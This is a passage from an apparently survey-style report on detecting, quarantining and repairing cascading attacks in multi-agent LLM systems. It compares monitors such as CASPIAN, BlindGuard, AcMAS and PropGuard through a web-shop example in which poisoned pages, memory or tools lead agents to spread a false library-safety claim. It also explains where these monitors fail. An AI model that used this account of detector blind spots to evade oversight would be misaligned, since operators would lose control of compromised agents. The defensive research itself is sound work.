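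Wu and colleagues tested groups of five equal agents, and hierarchies of five agents and two evaluators, against five ways of misleading peers. Average detection rates were 91% to 95%, compared with 87% to 91% for G-Safeguard. Without the backward calculation, the rate dropped to about 85%. But the attacks lowered the networks' accuracy on multiple-choice questions only from about 88% to between 76% and 79%, so most attacks probably failed to change the final answer. The detection rates may mainly reflect these failed attacks, which are easier to detect.

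The calculation cannot start until the network has an answer. This delay is acceptable if the agents can discuss a question again without the attacker, but not if the coder acts during the discussion.

### Influence through several channels

The researcher can also influence the coder without writing to it, by changing the shared project file or altering what a tool returns. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, May 2026) tracks influence through four channels while the network runs: messages, memory, tools, and records of how the agents carried out their work.

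For each pair of agents and each channel, CASPIAN estimates how much the first agent's activity improves predictions of what the second does next, compared with using the second agent's history alone. Venkatesh and colleagues call this causal influence, but stress that they mean prediction from recorded behaviour. If the coder and the researcher both react to the same web page, some of the apparent influence between them may come from the page instead.

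CASPIAN combines these estimates into a table of who influences whom, and calculates its two largest singular values, *λ*₁ and *λ*₂. These measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence. In normal teamwork, *λ*₁ is usually much larger than *λ*₂. In a cascade, the patterns grow and become more equal as influence feeds back through several routes. CASPIAN measures how equal they are with the gap

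*g* = 1 − *λ*₂/*λ*₁

and starts watching for a cascade when *λ*₁ and the sum of both values have risen and the gap has shrunk.

For example, if the values rise from 2.0 and 0.6 to 2.5 and 1.5, the sum grows from 2.6 to 4.0 and the gap shrinks from 0.7 to 0.4. CASPIAN can confirm the cascade at once if a path of sufficiently strong links runs through the network and the pattern has either changed abruptly or involves several channels. Otherwise it waits for 1/*g* turns, rounded up (here, three). It then confirms the cascade if the warning signs were present in at least half of those turns and at least one turn showed an abrupt change or involved several channels.

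The published test for an abrupt change adds nothing, because any increase in *λ*₂/*λ*₁ passes it. The test requires the relative increase in this ratio to exceed the shrinkage of the gap. That shrinkage equals the ratio's absolute increase, which is always smaller than the relative increase because the ratio starts below 1. Venkatesh and colleagues nevertheless report that this signal improved detection, so their program may not follow the published rule.

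CASPIAN attributes a cascade by identifying three agents. The origin has the most outgoing influence when the warning signs first appear. The amplifier sends out the most influence relative to what it receives, and the bridge both receives and passes on a lot of influence. In the web shop, the researcher might be the origin and the planner the bridge.

Venkatesh and colleagues ran 727 scenarios, 169 of them harmless, in each of four frameworks. The attacks manipulated agents' intentions, spread through tools and memory, or made agents act together. CASPIAN's AUC was 86 to 96, and it detected 63 to 83% of attacks within five turns. Detection was generally slowest in MetaGPT, where influence built up gradually across specialised roles. Using messages alone reduced CASPIAN's overall AUC from 91 to 81.

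In AutoGen, CASPIAN caught 79% of attacks within five turns, compared with 52% for BlindGuard and 48% for G-Safeguard. However, its designers chose the tests, which involve cascades through tools and memory that message-based detectors cannot fully observe.

On average, CASPIAN confirmed a cascade and identified these agents 1.5 to 2.7 turns after the cascade began. It identified the right origin in 73 to 86% of successful cascades, but got all three roles right in only 33 to 51%. Bridges were hardest to identify, because a busy hub also receives and passes on a lot of influence when nothing is wrong. Even a correctly identified origin isn't necessarily compromised, because an honest research agent that read a planted page is still the first agent in the network to spread the claim.

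### An overseer and a changing network

None of these scores takes account of what each agent is allowed to do. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses an overseer based on a language model to check for this. Before the network starts, the overseer draws a graph of all permitted messages and tool calls and lists the dangerous paths, and a security expert reviews the list. While the network runs, the overseer compares what happens with the graph.

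The overseer looks for problems at three levels: a final result that violates the task, a fault in one agent or tool, and a harmful sequence of steps that each look valid. If it finds a suspicious path, it rechecks the agents and messages along it more strictly. If they still look normal, it passes the case to a person.

He and colleagues tried this on an e-mail assistant with three agents and on Magentic-One, a Microsoft system with a central agent and three workers. The overseer detected an attempt to send unauthorised replies, an attempt to extract private calendar data, and malicious code disguised as part of a request for a summary. In the e-mail assistant, the attacks followed the same routes as normal work, so only the content and the details of the tool calls revealed them. These two case studies show that the approach can work but not how often it does. He and colleagues also assume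 that nobody has compromised the overseer, which needs privileged access to everything it monitors.

A network also changes after its developer has trained a detector. If the web shop adds a second researcher and a new payment provider, normal messages will start to look unusual. Detectors tested on fixed attacks may also do worse against attackers who adapt to them. *OpenEvoShield* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, July 2026) responds by updating its description of attacks quickly and its description of normal behaviour slowly.

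In each round, the centre of the normal range moves a fraction *α* of the way towards the latest behaviour. If *α* is 0.02, ten rounds of a new pattern move the centre 18% of the way, and if it is 0.2, they move it 89% of the way. A small *α* keeps a short burst of strange messages from becoming the new normal, but it delays recognising the second researcher as normal. OpenEvoShield can also label an attack "unknown" instead of assigning it to a known category.

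Zhang and colleagues tested OpenEvoShield over 100 rounds in four layouts. Conditions were stable for the first 30 rounds. Over the next 40, a new attack variant appeared every five rounds while normal behaviour shifted, and the last 30 introduced entirely new kinds of attack. They report that it detected most of the new attacks with few false alarms and did better than detectors that were not updated. However, the published rule for updating the attack description uses the correct label for each round. In real use, someone would have to establish after every round whether an attack had happened, which is much of what the detector is supposed to do.

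| Detector | Networks | Attacks | Detection | Time of verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Four layouts, up to 80 agents | Instructions, tools, memory | AUC 94–100 for familiar attacks, 60–64 for an unfamiliar one | End of each round |
| BlindGuard | Four layouts, up to 50 agents | Instructions, tools, memory | AUC 60–94 | End of each round |
| XG-Guard | Four layouts | Instructions, tools, memory | AUC 87–99.6 | End of each round |
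| Wu and colleagues | 5 equal agents, or 5 with 2 evaluators | Five ways of misleading peers | 91–95% of attackers found | After the final answer |
| SentinelAgent | E-mail assistant (3 agents), Magentic-One (4 agents) | Unauthorised replies, data theft, malicious code | Two case studies | During the run |
| CASPIAN | Four frameworks | Intentions, tools and memory, coordination | AUC 86–96 | Within five turns for 63–83% of attacks |
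| OpenEvoShield | Four layouts, 100 rounds | Instructions, tools, memory, new types | Most new attacks found | Each round |

CASPIAN's AUC measures how well it separates attacked runs from harmless ones, while the AUCs of the first three detectors measure how well they separate agents within a run.

### The honest dissenter

Suppose the researcher has convinced the planner and the coder that 4.2 is safe. The reviewer then reads the release notes, finds the security hole and correctly objects, but it is now the only agent that disagrees.

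Under BlindGuard's formula, the reviewer is the most suspicious agent. If the three mistaken agents have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.4 to the reviewer, each of them scores −(1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4)/4 = −0.80. The reviewer scores −(1 + 3 × 0.4)/4 = −0.55, the highest of the four. XG-Guard has the same problem, because its theme is an average over all agents and three of the four now support 4.2. Pan and colleagues state that this approach assumes most agents are benign. But two of the three mistaken agents are honest, so the approach needs a majority that is both honest and uninfected.

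Wu and colleagues' backward calculation gives the same result. If the reviewer objects from the start, the other three agents reject its objection, and the network chooses 4.2, the reviewer's score is −1 and everyone else's is 1. These are the scores from the earlier example, with the reviewer in the researcher's place, because the formula does not include which version is safe.

The reviewer may look suspicious even if it wins the argument. CASPIAN could detect the reviewer's influence suddenly spreading through messages, the project file and the program, and flag it as the origin of a cascade. G-Safeguard might do better if its training data included honest agents that argued for an unpopular but correct answer. But in the staged attacks on multiple-choice questions, the attackers were the ones assigned to persuade their peers, so a persistent reviewer could resemble them.

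Disagreement is still useful evidence. In the debates that Becker and colleagues studied, misinformed agents disagreed with their peers far more often than uninformed ones did. But most agents are honest, so most dissenters may be too. If 5% of agents are compromised and these dissent 70% of the time, while honest agents dissent 20% of the time, the probability that a dissenter is compromised is

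0.05 × 0.7 / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 16%

About five in six dissenters would then be honest. A high suspicion score is therefore a good reason to check an agent's evidence first, but not to cut the agent off unchecked. In the web shop, a validator that opens the release notes can settle the dispute in the reviewer's favour, even though the reviewer is outnumbered three to one.

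## Quarantine rules and the cost of wrong isolation

While a validator checks the release notes, the network must either deliver the claim that version 4.2 is safe or hold it back. Delivering it with a warning is risky, because checking claims without blocking them gave almost no protection in tests by Xie and colleagues. Holding it back is a quarantine, which keeps a claim, message, memory entry or agent from influencing others. A quarantine may also isolate a sound message or an honest agent, and this wrong isolation can stop work that was going well.

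### The parts of a quarantine rule

A complete quarantine rule has five parts. The unit is what the rule holds back. The trigger is the event that starts the quarantine, such as a failed check or a suspicion score above a threshold. The scope is the recipients and files that the unit can no longer reach and the actions it can no longer take. The duration limits how long the quarantine lasts, and the release condition is what must happen before it can end.

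The choice of unit largely determines the cost of a mistake:

| Unit | What the network loses if the alarm is false |
|---|---|
| Claim | One fact, while the rest of the message arrives |
| Message | Every sound claim in the message |
| Memory entry | The stored fact, in every later task that needs it |
| Link | Everything one agent would have told another |
| Agent | All of the agent's work |

For the web shop, a rule for claims could read as follows:

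- Unit: any claim that a version of a library is safe to install.
- Trigger: an agent sends such a claim and the shop has not checked that version against the publisher's release notes today.
- Scope: software between the agents removes the claim from the message, keeps it out of the project file and refuses any request to install that version. The rest of the message goes through.
- Duration: until the check is finished, but no longer than 24 hours.
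- Release: a program fetches the release notes from the publisher, and a validator finds no open security hole listed for that version. If the validator finds one, or if 24 hours pass without a result, the claim stays blocked and the software passes the case to a person.

When the researcher recommends 4.2, the coder receives the rest of the message and can work on something else. The validator finds the hole, and 4.2 never reaches the payment program. If the researcher had correctly recommended 4.3, the same rule would have delayed the shop by only the few minutes needed for the check.

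The trigger doesn't depend on how suspicious the sender looks, so the rule treats an honest dissenter like everyone else. The rule applies only to claims that a version is safe, so the reviewer's warning that 4.2 has a hole reaches the coder at once, even if all the other agents disagree. A false warning could delay a useful update, but in a payment program that delay usually does less harm than a false assurance.

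A suspect agent must not be able to end its own quarantine. Joint guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommends that designers or operators decide when an action needs human approval, and that agents never change their own privileges. It also gives an example of a narrow quarantine, which holds requests to delete logs until a person has reviewed them.

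### Cutting links in one direction or both

If an attacker controls the researcher and keeps inventing new claims, a rule for claims is not enough, and the shop also needs a rule that applies to agents. G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, two of the detectors that flag agents from a graph of their messages, isolate an agent by cutting its communication links, which is called edge pruning.

If *E* is the set of one-way links and (*i*, *j*) is the link on which agent *i* writes to agent *j*, cutting outgoing links leaves

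*E*′ = {(*i*, *j*) in *E* : *i* is not flagged}

Cutting both directions also removes every link whose receiver *j* is flagged. Miao and colleagues call BlindGuard's pruning bidirectional, but their published formula removes only the outgoing links. The web shop's mesh of four agents has twelve one-way links. Flagging the researcher leaves nine if the network cuts only outgoing links and six if it cuts both directions.

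Cutting the researcher's outgoing links stops its messages but still lets it read what its peers write. If it is honest but infected, it can learn that 4.2 has a hole and return with up-to-date information. However, an attacker who controls it would keep receiving the shop's plans and any confidential data in the messages. Cutting links in both directions prevents this, but an honest agent then misses the correction. The better choice depends on whether the agent is compromised or only infected, which detectors often cannot tell.

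Both kinds of pruning leave the other routes open. A researcher agent without links can still write to the project file or use its tools, so the rule must also cover those permissions.

Pruning the source also does little about agents that have already adopted the claim. In the five-agent mesh that Xie and colleagues measured, removing one agent lowers the spectral radius from 4 to 3. With their fitted values, the claim's initial growth factor falls only from 2.455 to 2.085. If one of the four remaining agents has already adopted the claim, its reach still roughly doubles each round at first.

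### When the suspect is the hub

If the web shop's agents form a star with the planner as hub, there are six one-way links. Cutting the researcher's outgoing link removes one of them, and the other agents carry on without its findings. Cutting the planner's outgoing links removes three, so the coder, researcher and reviewer can still report to the planner but receive no new assignments and no news from each other. Cutting the planner's links in both directions leaves none of the four agents able to communicate.

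An attacker also does the most damage at the hub, so the shop can hardly leave a compromised planner in place. It can prepare by keeping a standby planner that receives the user's original request but not the first planner's messages, which may contain the false claim. A less resource-intensive option is to keep the planner connected but have a validator compare every assignment with the user's request before the leaves receive it. The leaves can also finish the tasks they already have, provided none depends on a suspect claim.

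Among the four network layouts that Miao and colleagues tested, pruning reduced attack success most in the star, from 33% to 14% on average over six tests. But attack success does not measure whether a network still completes its tasks, so a star that stopped working altogether could still look well protected. The averages also do not separate networks that lost their hub from networks that lost a leaf.

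### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a network has nine honest agents and one compromised agent, and works for ten rounds. In each round, the detector wrongly flags each honest agent with a probability of 2%, and one alarm is enough to cut an agent off for good. An honest agent survives all ten rounds with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The expected number of honest agents that the rule cuts off is

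9 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 1.6

The chance that the network keeps all nine is 0.98⁹⁰, or only 16%.

A more patient rule waits for two alarms in consecutive rounds. If alarms are independent, the chance of two in a given pair of rounds is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. Ten rounds contain nine such pairs, so the rule cuts off each honest agent with a probability of about 0.35%, and the expected number falls to about 0.03. The benefit shrinks as the detector gets worse:

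| False alarms per agent and round | Honest agents cut off after one alarm | After two consecutive alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 8.0 | 2.5 |

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that false alarms are independent. An honest reviewer that looks suspicious because it disagrees with everyone will probably disagree again in the next round. If the overall rate stays at 2% but an agent that has just caused a false alarm has a 50% chance of causing another, the patient rule isolates about 0.45 honest agents on average. That is still fewer than 1.6, but it is fourteen times as many as if false alarms were independent, and the isolated agents are likely to be the ones with the most useful objections.

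Waiting also gives the attacker another round. In the mesh of five agents, the fitted values imply that a claim starting from one agent reaches 49% coverage after one round and 78% after two. The delay is often longer than one round because the detector must catch the compromised agent twice in a row. If the detector has a 60% chance of catching the agent in each round, independently of the other rounds, the average wait is 1.7 rounds for one alarm and 4.4 for two in a row.

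A network can avoid most of this trade-off by responding in two steps. After one alarm, it holds the agent's messages for a round while a validator examines them, and after a second consecutive alarm, it cuts the links. A false alarm then usually delays an honest agent by one round instead of removing it. With the numbers above, honest agents lose an average of 7.7 agent-rounds (one agent missing one round) in total if a single alarm triggers a permanent cut, and about 1.6 if it triggers a one-round hold.

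The balance looks worse still when attacks are rare. Suppose one run in a hundred contains a compromised agent and the other 99 each have ten honest ones. Even if it never misses an attacker, the one-alarm rule cuts off about 180 honest agents for each compromised agent, compared with three or four under the two-alarm rule. Detector tests in which every network contains an attacker don't count the honest agents cut off in attack-free runs.

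BlindGuard's test procedure also hides the harm of isolating honest agents. The detector always flagged exactly as many agents as were compromised, so it cut off one honest agent for every compromised agent it missed. The attack success rate does not separately count the work lost as a result.

### Correcting an agent instead of removing it

False alarms matter less if the response leaves the agent in place. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called AcMAS that does this. It examines a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes internally while processing text, and alters them when they look abnormal.

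AcMAS first records activations from clean runs. For each answer, it takes the activations of the model's last layer at the final token, scales the list to length 1 and averages the lists into a prototype of normal work, *μ*. It then measures how far a new list of activations *h* points away from that prototype:

*d* = 1 − similarity(*h*, *μ*)

AcMAS flags the agent if *d* exceeds 0.12. It then has the model write the answer again while shifting its activations towards the prototype:

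*h*′ = *h* + *λ*(*μ* − *h*)

The strength *λ* rises from 0 at a distance of 0.12 to 1 at a distance of 0.35. At a distance of 0.20, *λ* is (0.20 − 0.12)/(0.35 − 0.12), or about 0.35, so the activations move roughly a third of the way.

In an example from the AcMAS paper, three agents must find the country where the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. The first identifies J. R. R. Tolkien, the second looks up his birthplace, and the third names the country. A poisoned memory entry makes the second agent answer "England". Isolating that agent stops the false answer, but the task still fails because the third agent has no birthplace to use. With AcMAS, the second agent answers "Bloemfontein" and the network produces the correct answer, "South Africa".

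The tests used five attack settings that altered prompts, tool outputs or memories, using false content written to look like ordinary material. Agents acted either in rounds or asynchronously, meaning each agent acted as soon as its input was ready. The completion and attack figures below are averages over the five settings.

| Defence | Tasks completed | Successful attacks | False alarms, in rounds | False alarms, asynchronous |
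|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard (isolation) | 83% | 13% | 20–26% | 45–50% |
| BlindGuard (isolation) | 78% | 22% | 30–35% | 52–56% |
| AcMAS (correction) | 97% | 3% | 4–6% | 5–7% |

A task counted as completed if the network produced any final answer, right or wrong, so the accuracy figures are more informative. On commonsense questions, the networks were right 98.9% of the time without an attack and 16.1% under attack with no defence. G-Safeguard raised this to 78.9% and AcMAS to 98.6%. On HotPotQA, whose questions require several linked facts, accuracy was 62.1% without an attack, 4.4% under attack with no defence, 35.5% with G-Safeguard and 61.9% with AcMAS. G-Safeguard's isolation was thus much better than no defence, but the networks still lost a good part of their normal accuracy.

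Xu and colleagues tested the remedy separately from the detector by keeping AcMAS's detector but isolating the agents it flagged. On HotPotQA, completion fell from 98% to 68%, and attack success rose from 5% to 15%. G-Safeguard also had 68% completion and 15% attack success, despite a much less accurate detector. This is odd, because a detector with fewer false alarms should cut off fewer honest agents. Isolating even one correctly flagged agent may be enough to break the task, since each of the five agents has a job that no other agent can do.

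At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the one-alarm rule from the previous calculation would cut off an average of 3.6 of nine honest agents in ten rounds. Correcting flagged agents instead of isolating them keeps all nine working. Each false alarm then requires regenerating one answer, which the researchers put at about 12% of the normal processing time, and may reduce accuracy if the shift distorts a sound answer. AcMAS therefore makes each false alarm less harmful, in addition to reducing the number of false alarms.

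At full strength, the correction formula replaces the agent's activations with an average from clean runs. It is surprising that accuracy recovers so fully, because that average contains nothing specific to the question. The correction also leaves the poisoned memory entry in place, so the agent may need correcting again the next time it reads that entry.

AcMAS depends heavily on its prototype of normal work. When the researchers built the prototype from commonsense questions and then switched to tasks with tools, AcMAS flagged every honest agent. The false-alarm rate fell to 16% only after they added 200 clean runs of the new kind, though they say building a new prototype from scratch takes only 50 to 100. In a network that isolates flagged agents, such a change of task would stop all work. If the network corrected flagged agents instead, they would all keep working, but AcMAS would push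 them towards the way agents behave on a different task.

AcMAS is also limited to models that the owner runs on hardware they control, because it must read and change the model's activations. The tests used four models with published weights, including gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V3. An operator whose agents use models through a company's API cannot use AcMAS, and the method cannot correct an agent that belongs to another firm. Xu and colleagues expect it to suit networks that keep sensitive work on local models and send only harder questions to outside ones. They leave the problem of attackers who adapt to the detector for future work.

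### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops a process without identifying which agent is at fault. In ordinary software, it monitors calls to a service and blocks further calls for a while if too many fail. Velida's *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents* describes a health data assistant whose breaker, by default, blocks calls when 10% fail within 30 seconds. Repeated failures are expensive in agent systems because each retry resends the whole conversation to the language model.

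This breaker would not stop the researcher's recommendation, because it reacts only to calls that fail visibly, and the message about 4.2 arrives without an error. To stop cascades, a breaker needs to react to the content or spread of claims, for example when three claims are rejected in one round or the same claim appears in several agents' work within minutes.

A breaker's main advantage is that it needs only a warning that a cascade is under way, so it can act before anyone knows which agent is responsible. CASPIAN sometimes misidentified the origin of a cascade, and a rule that cut off the supposed origin would then isolate the wrong agent.

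A false alarm from a network-wide breaker stops every agent. With a false-alarm rate of 2% per round for the network as a whole, the breaker would halt 18% of sound ten-round runs. If it tripped whenever a detector flagged any of nine honest agents, each with a 2% false-alarm rate per round, it would halt 84%. It is therefore better to put the breaker in front of a single step that is hard to undo. In the web shop, it could block changes to the live payment program while the agents continue to research, write and test.

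### A model that reads but cannot act

A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools or permissions, and the agent that can act never sees the text itself. The quarantine is in place from the start, so nothing has to look wrong to trigger it.

In the web shop, a quarantined model could read the web pages about the library and fill in a form with two fields, one for a version number and one for "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". Ordinary software would reject anything else, and the coder would receive only the completed form. If a page contained a hidden instruction to send the customer list to a stranger, it might mislead the quarantined model, but that model could not send anything, and the instruction could not reach the coder through the form.

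Two proposals divide the work similarly. Joel Fokou argues in the preprint *Parallax*, quoted in *The Guardians* (2026), that the system that reasons about actions must be "structurally unable to execute them", with an independent validator between it and the system that carries them out. Fokou's division is broader because it covers all reasoning about actions, not only the reading of untrusted text. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them.

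The pattern protects much less against false claims than against planted instructions, because a false "4.2, safe" still fits the form. The form also excludes useful information, such as a note that 4.3 needs a newer database, so the shop loses a little with every message instead of a lot after a false alarm. A free-text field would let such notes through, but it would also reopen the route for planted instructions.

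### What the guidance recommends and what researchers have tested

Official recommendations cover most of these measures. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit-led security community, included cascading failures in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. As Velida quotes it, the entry recommends sandboxes, minimal permissions and divided networks to contain failures. It also recommends that developers check high-risk outputs before passing them on, and "throttle or pause on anomalies". The guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommends automatically cutting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

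| Recommendation | Source | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal permissions from the start | OWASP, Australian Signals Directorate | In tests by Lupinacci and colleagues, three models did not carry out a peer's harmful command when their tool could do very little |
| Automatic cuts in permissions | Australian Signals Directorate | Nipu and colleagues simulated such a controller with one artificial agent |
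| Checks before other agents use an output | OWASP, Australian Signals Directorate | Xie and colleagues' layer reached 88 to 93% safe completion |
| A policy check outside the model | OWASP | Zhu and colleagues' program blocked every request with an invalid proof |
| Pausing on anomalies | OWASP, Australian Signals Directorate | CASPIAN detected 63 to 83% of attacks within five turns, which shows how soon a pause could begin |
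| Human approval for high-risk steps | OWASP, Australian Signals Directorate | None of the experiments above measured human reviewers |

The recommendations put more weight on permanent boundaries than most of the experiments, which mainly tested filters and isolation after an alarm. This is sensible because a permanent boundary cannot produce a false alarm. Denying the coder access to customer data protects that data whether or not a detector works. The advice on automatic cuts is harder to apply because someone must first define "unexpected" behaviour, and the false-alarm calculation depends on that definition.

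A clean network of ten agents with a false-alarm rate of 2% produces, on average, two false alarms in a ten-round job. If the web shop ran fifty such jobs a day and a person had to approve every release from quarantine, that person would review about a hundred false alarms daily and might soon approve releases without looking. Requiring human approval only for changes to the payment program would keep the number of reviews manageable.

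Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes how owners can restrict or disable an agent in the company's products, and says that such agents cannot change their own logic unless someone republishes them. The paper is a vendor's description of its own features and does not measure how well they contain a cascade.

Who can enforce a quarantine depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a report prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may share an environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The report offers this as a framework and makes no policy recommendations. Its main message is that the available controls move further out of an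 organisation's reach with each setting.

In almost all the isolation experiments, a single owner can read every message and cut any link. If the web shop hires its researcher from another company, it can refuse that agent's messages and revoke its access to the project file, but it cannot inspect the agent's memory, correct its activations or stop it from giving the same advice to other shops. For that, the shop would need an agreement with the other company on who reports a suspect agent, who may suspend it and what evidence is enough to bring it back.

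## Repairing infected agents and shared state

After the web shop isolates its researcher, no new recommendations of version 4.2 arrive, but the payment program is still running 4.2. Yang and colleagues stress that "containment is not recovery", because containment only stops further spread. Recovery means finding everything derived from the fault, revoking authority that other agents inherited, repairing the stored state and verifying the result.

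Suppose the isolation came a week after the researcher's first message. By then, the false claim could have left all of these remains:

| Remains | In the web shop | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The project file lists 4.2 as the safe version | Correct the entry |
| Summary | The planner's report says all libraries are up to date | Rewrite it from checked facts |
| Plan | The planner has postponed the next update by three months | Plan again |
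| Code | The payment program uses 4.2, and its tests pass only with 4.2 | Install 4.3 and adapt both |
| Permission | The researcher's access token for the project file still works | Revoke it |
| New agent | The coder has created a test-writing agent with a copy of its memory | Correct or replace that agent |
| Outside effect | Customers have paid by card through a program with a security hole | Look for misuse and inform customers |

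These remains can all do harm without the researcher's links. The summary is the easiest to overlook because it depends on the false claim without mentioning 4.2.

### Replacing attackers and correcting the infected

*INFA-Guard* reports an experiment in which attackers acted for one round before researchers defended the network against either the attackers alone or both attackers and infected agents. When the defence targeted only the attackers, the attack success rate by the third round was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks.

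The INFA-Guard system therefore treats compromised and infected agents differently. It counts an agent as infected if the attacker has not altered it but its answer changed from correct to wrong during the discussion.

Like G-Safeguard, INFA-Guard runs a graph neural network on the discussion after each round. It uses each agent's latest message, the change since the previous round and the average over all rounds to estimate separately how likely the agent is to be compromised and how likely it is to be infected.

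The training also uses the fact that an infected agent must have got the false content from somewhere. It adds a penalty for infected agents without a suspicious neighbour:

*q*(1 − *a*)²(1 − *b*)²

Here *q* is the estimated probability that the agent is infected, and *a* and *b* are the highest probabilities that any neighbour is compromised or infected. If *q* is 0.8 and both *a* and *b* are 0.1, the penalty is 0.52. If one neighbour is compromised with probability 0.9, the penalty drops to 0.006. This reasoning assumes that false claims travel along links. A coder that got the false claim about 4.2 from the project file might have no suspicious neighbour, so the system could clear it or blame an honest peer.

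INFA-Guard replaces each compromised agent with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker. It leaves infected agents in place and has GPT-4o rewrite their latest replies. In the web shop, removing all compromised and infected agents would remove the researcher, planner and coder, leaving only the reviewer. INFA-Guard would keep all four positions filled, so correct messages could still reach the infected agents.

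The table shows attack success rates after three rounds for GPT-4o mini agents in random layouts.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (commonsense questions) | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Tools | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

When the researchers replaced the repair step with pruning, the attack success rate rose to 12.9%, the largest increase from removing any single component. In networks of 50 agents, which they describe as "self-healing", the attack success rate fell only from 10.2% to 9.2% over three rounds. The tool attacks are better evidence of healing, because their success rate fell from 6.2% to 2.1%.

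Some of the advantage over G-Safeguard may come from GPT-4o being a stronger model than the agents it corrected, since it was instructed to give the correct answer as well as to remove harmful content. The replacement rule also suits these tests better than the web shop, because the test agents all answered the same question and could stand in for one another. Replacing the shop's researcher with a copy of the reviewer would leave the shop without a researcher. Rewriting a reply also does not clean the infected agent's memory.

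### Tracing the spread back to its source

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes repairing the places where false content entered and then rerunning the later steps. It treats each agent's work in each round as a separate step, and links that step to the same agent's next step and to the next step of any agent that used its message.

A graph neural network first scores the steps by their responses alone, which takes little compute. Starting from the three most suspicious steps, an inspector based on a small Qwen model reads the full records of nearby steps, including messages, memory and tool outputs. It selects which steps to add to the suspected path and when to stop. Yan and colleagues trained the inspector on staged attacks, rewarding paths that matched the true spread and applying a small penalty for each extra step.

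GPT-4o mini then examines every step on the path. For each step it judges harmful, it also identifies whether the risk came from a message, a tool, memory or the agent itself. Harmful steps with no harmful step before them count as the origins. Depending on the diagnosis, PropGuard suppresses a planted instruction, cleans a memory, reruns a tool or generates a new response. It then reruns every later step that an origin could have influenced, in the original order.

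If a poisoned memory had misled the web shop's researcher, PropGuard would clean that memory. The planner and coder had only received messages, so they would redo their work using the researcher's new answer and need no separate correction.

The following figures are averages over five attack settings. A task succeeded if most agents gave the right answer or, in tool attacks, resisted the attack.

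| Layout | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, G-Safeguard | Attack success, PropGuard | Task success, no defence | Task success, G-Safeguard | Task success, PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 38% | 21% | 10% | 63% | 81% | 89% |
| Tree | 40% | 20% | 10% | 64% | 81% | 92% |
| Star | 43% | 20% | 12% | 57% | 79% | 89% |
| Random | 42% | 23% | 10% | 58% | 78% | 91% |

Yan and colleagues had trained the inspector only on random layouts, so it evidently transfers well to the other layouts. When they pruned agents instead of repairing the origins, attack success rose by only 3 to 4 points but task success fell by 7 to 10, so the main benefit of repair over pruning was higher task success.

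They also tested INFA-Guard. Tool attacks in random layouts succeeded 17.7% of the time against it, compared with 2.1% in its own paper, even though undefended systems were attacked successfully less often in their tests (48.3%) than in that paper (67.5%). A defence can therefore perform much worse in other tests than in its own paper.

In one case, eight agents discussed whether light fixtures are a fixed asset, and poisoned memories led three of them to say no. The first scoring step ranked three honest agents as the most suspicious, although two of them still gave the right answer. The inspector then found all three attackers, but the diagnosis also treated one honest agent as an origin of the error. This mistake only meant regenerating one extra answer, and all eight agents then answered correctly.

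Targeted repair can still require re-running most steps. In another case, PropGuard repaired three of 24 steps, but these had influenced every agent in the next two rounds, so it had to run 19 steps again. Re-running also works only if the correct information is available. It was available in both cases, because most agents had known the right answer before the discussion. But a web shop researcher without the release notes might recommend 4.2 again.

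### Returning to a checkpoint

A simpler method is rollback, which restores a checkpoint, or saved copy, from before the fault. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) distinguishes checkpoints of the agent framework, of the workspace and of the whole operating system or virtual machine.

Restoring last week's files would remove 4.2 from the shop's payment program, but it would also erase a week of unrelated work. A checkpoint from after the researcher's first message would restore the false claim. If the shop rolls back only the files, the coder's running conversation still contains the claim, so the coder may install 4.2 again. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) makes the same point about databases, where reverting a record does not remove the reasoning based on it from a model's context.

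Rollback can also make an agent repeat an action. Suppose the coder ordered a support contract just before the rollback. The restored coder has no record of the order and may place it again in slightly different words, so the seller's server treats it as a new order. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), retrying is safe only if there is evidence that the first request did not take effect, the service recognises duplicates, or repeating the request changes nothing.

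### Deleting by provenance

Selective deletion removes only what rests on the false claim, but it needs complete provenance records. Zhao, Dai and colleagues show this with experiments in *MEMOREPAIR* (2026). When they deleted or corrected stored items in six existing memory systems, or changed the tools behind those items, between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained in use.

Their own system first withdraws everything derived from the faulty item, then rebuilds what it can from sound sources. It returns a rebuilt item to use only if the item passes tests and everything the item depends on has been repaired. If the provenance records are complete, no outdated item stays in use. But the system restored only 5 to 45% of the items it considered for rebuilding, and attempting every possible repair would have restored only slightly more.

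Losing a few provenance links can leave many affected items in use. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links between items, 17.7% of affected items remained in use, and removing 5% left 61.8%. Roughly these figures would be expected if the system could find a typical item only through an unbroken chain of about 19 links, since 1 − 0.99¹⁹ is about 17% and 1 − 0.95¹⁹ about 62%. In the web shop, if the system didn't record that the planner's summary used the project file, the repair would miss the summary and any plan based on it.

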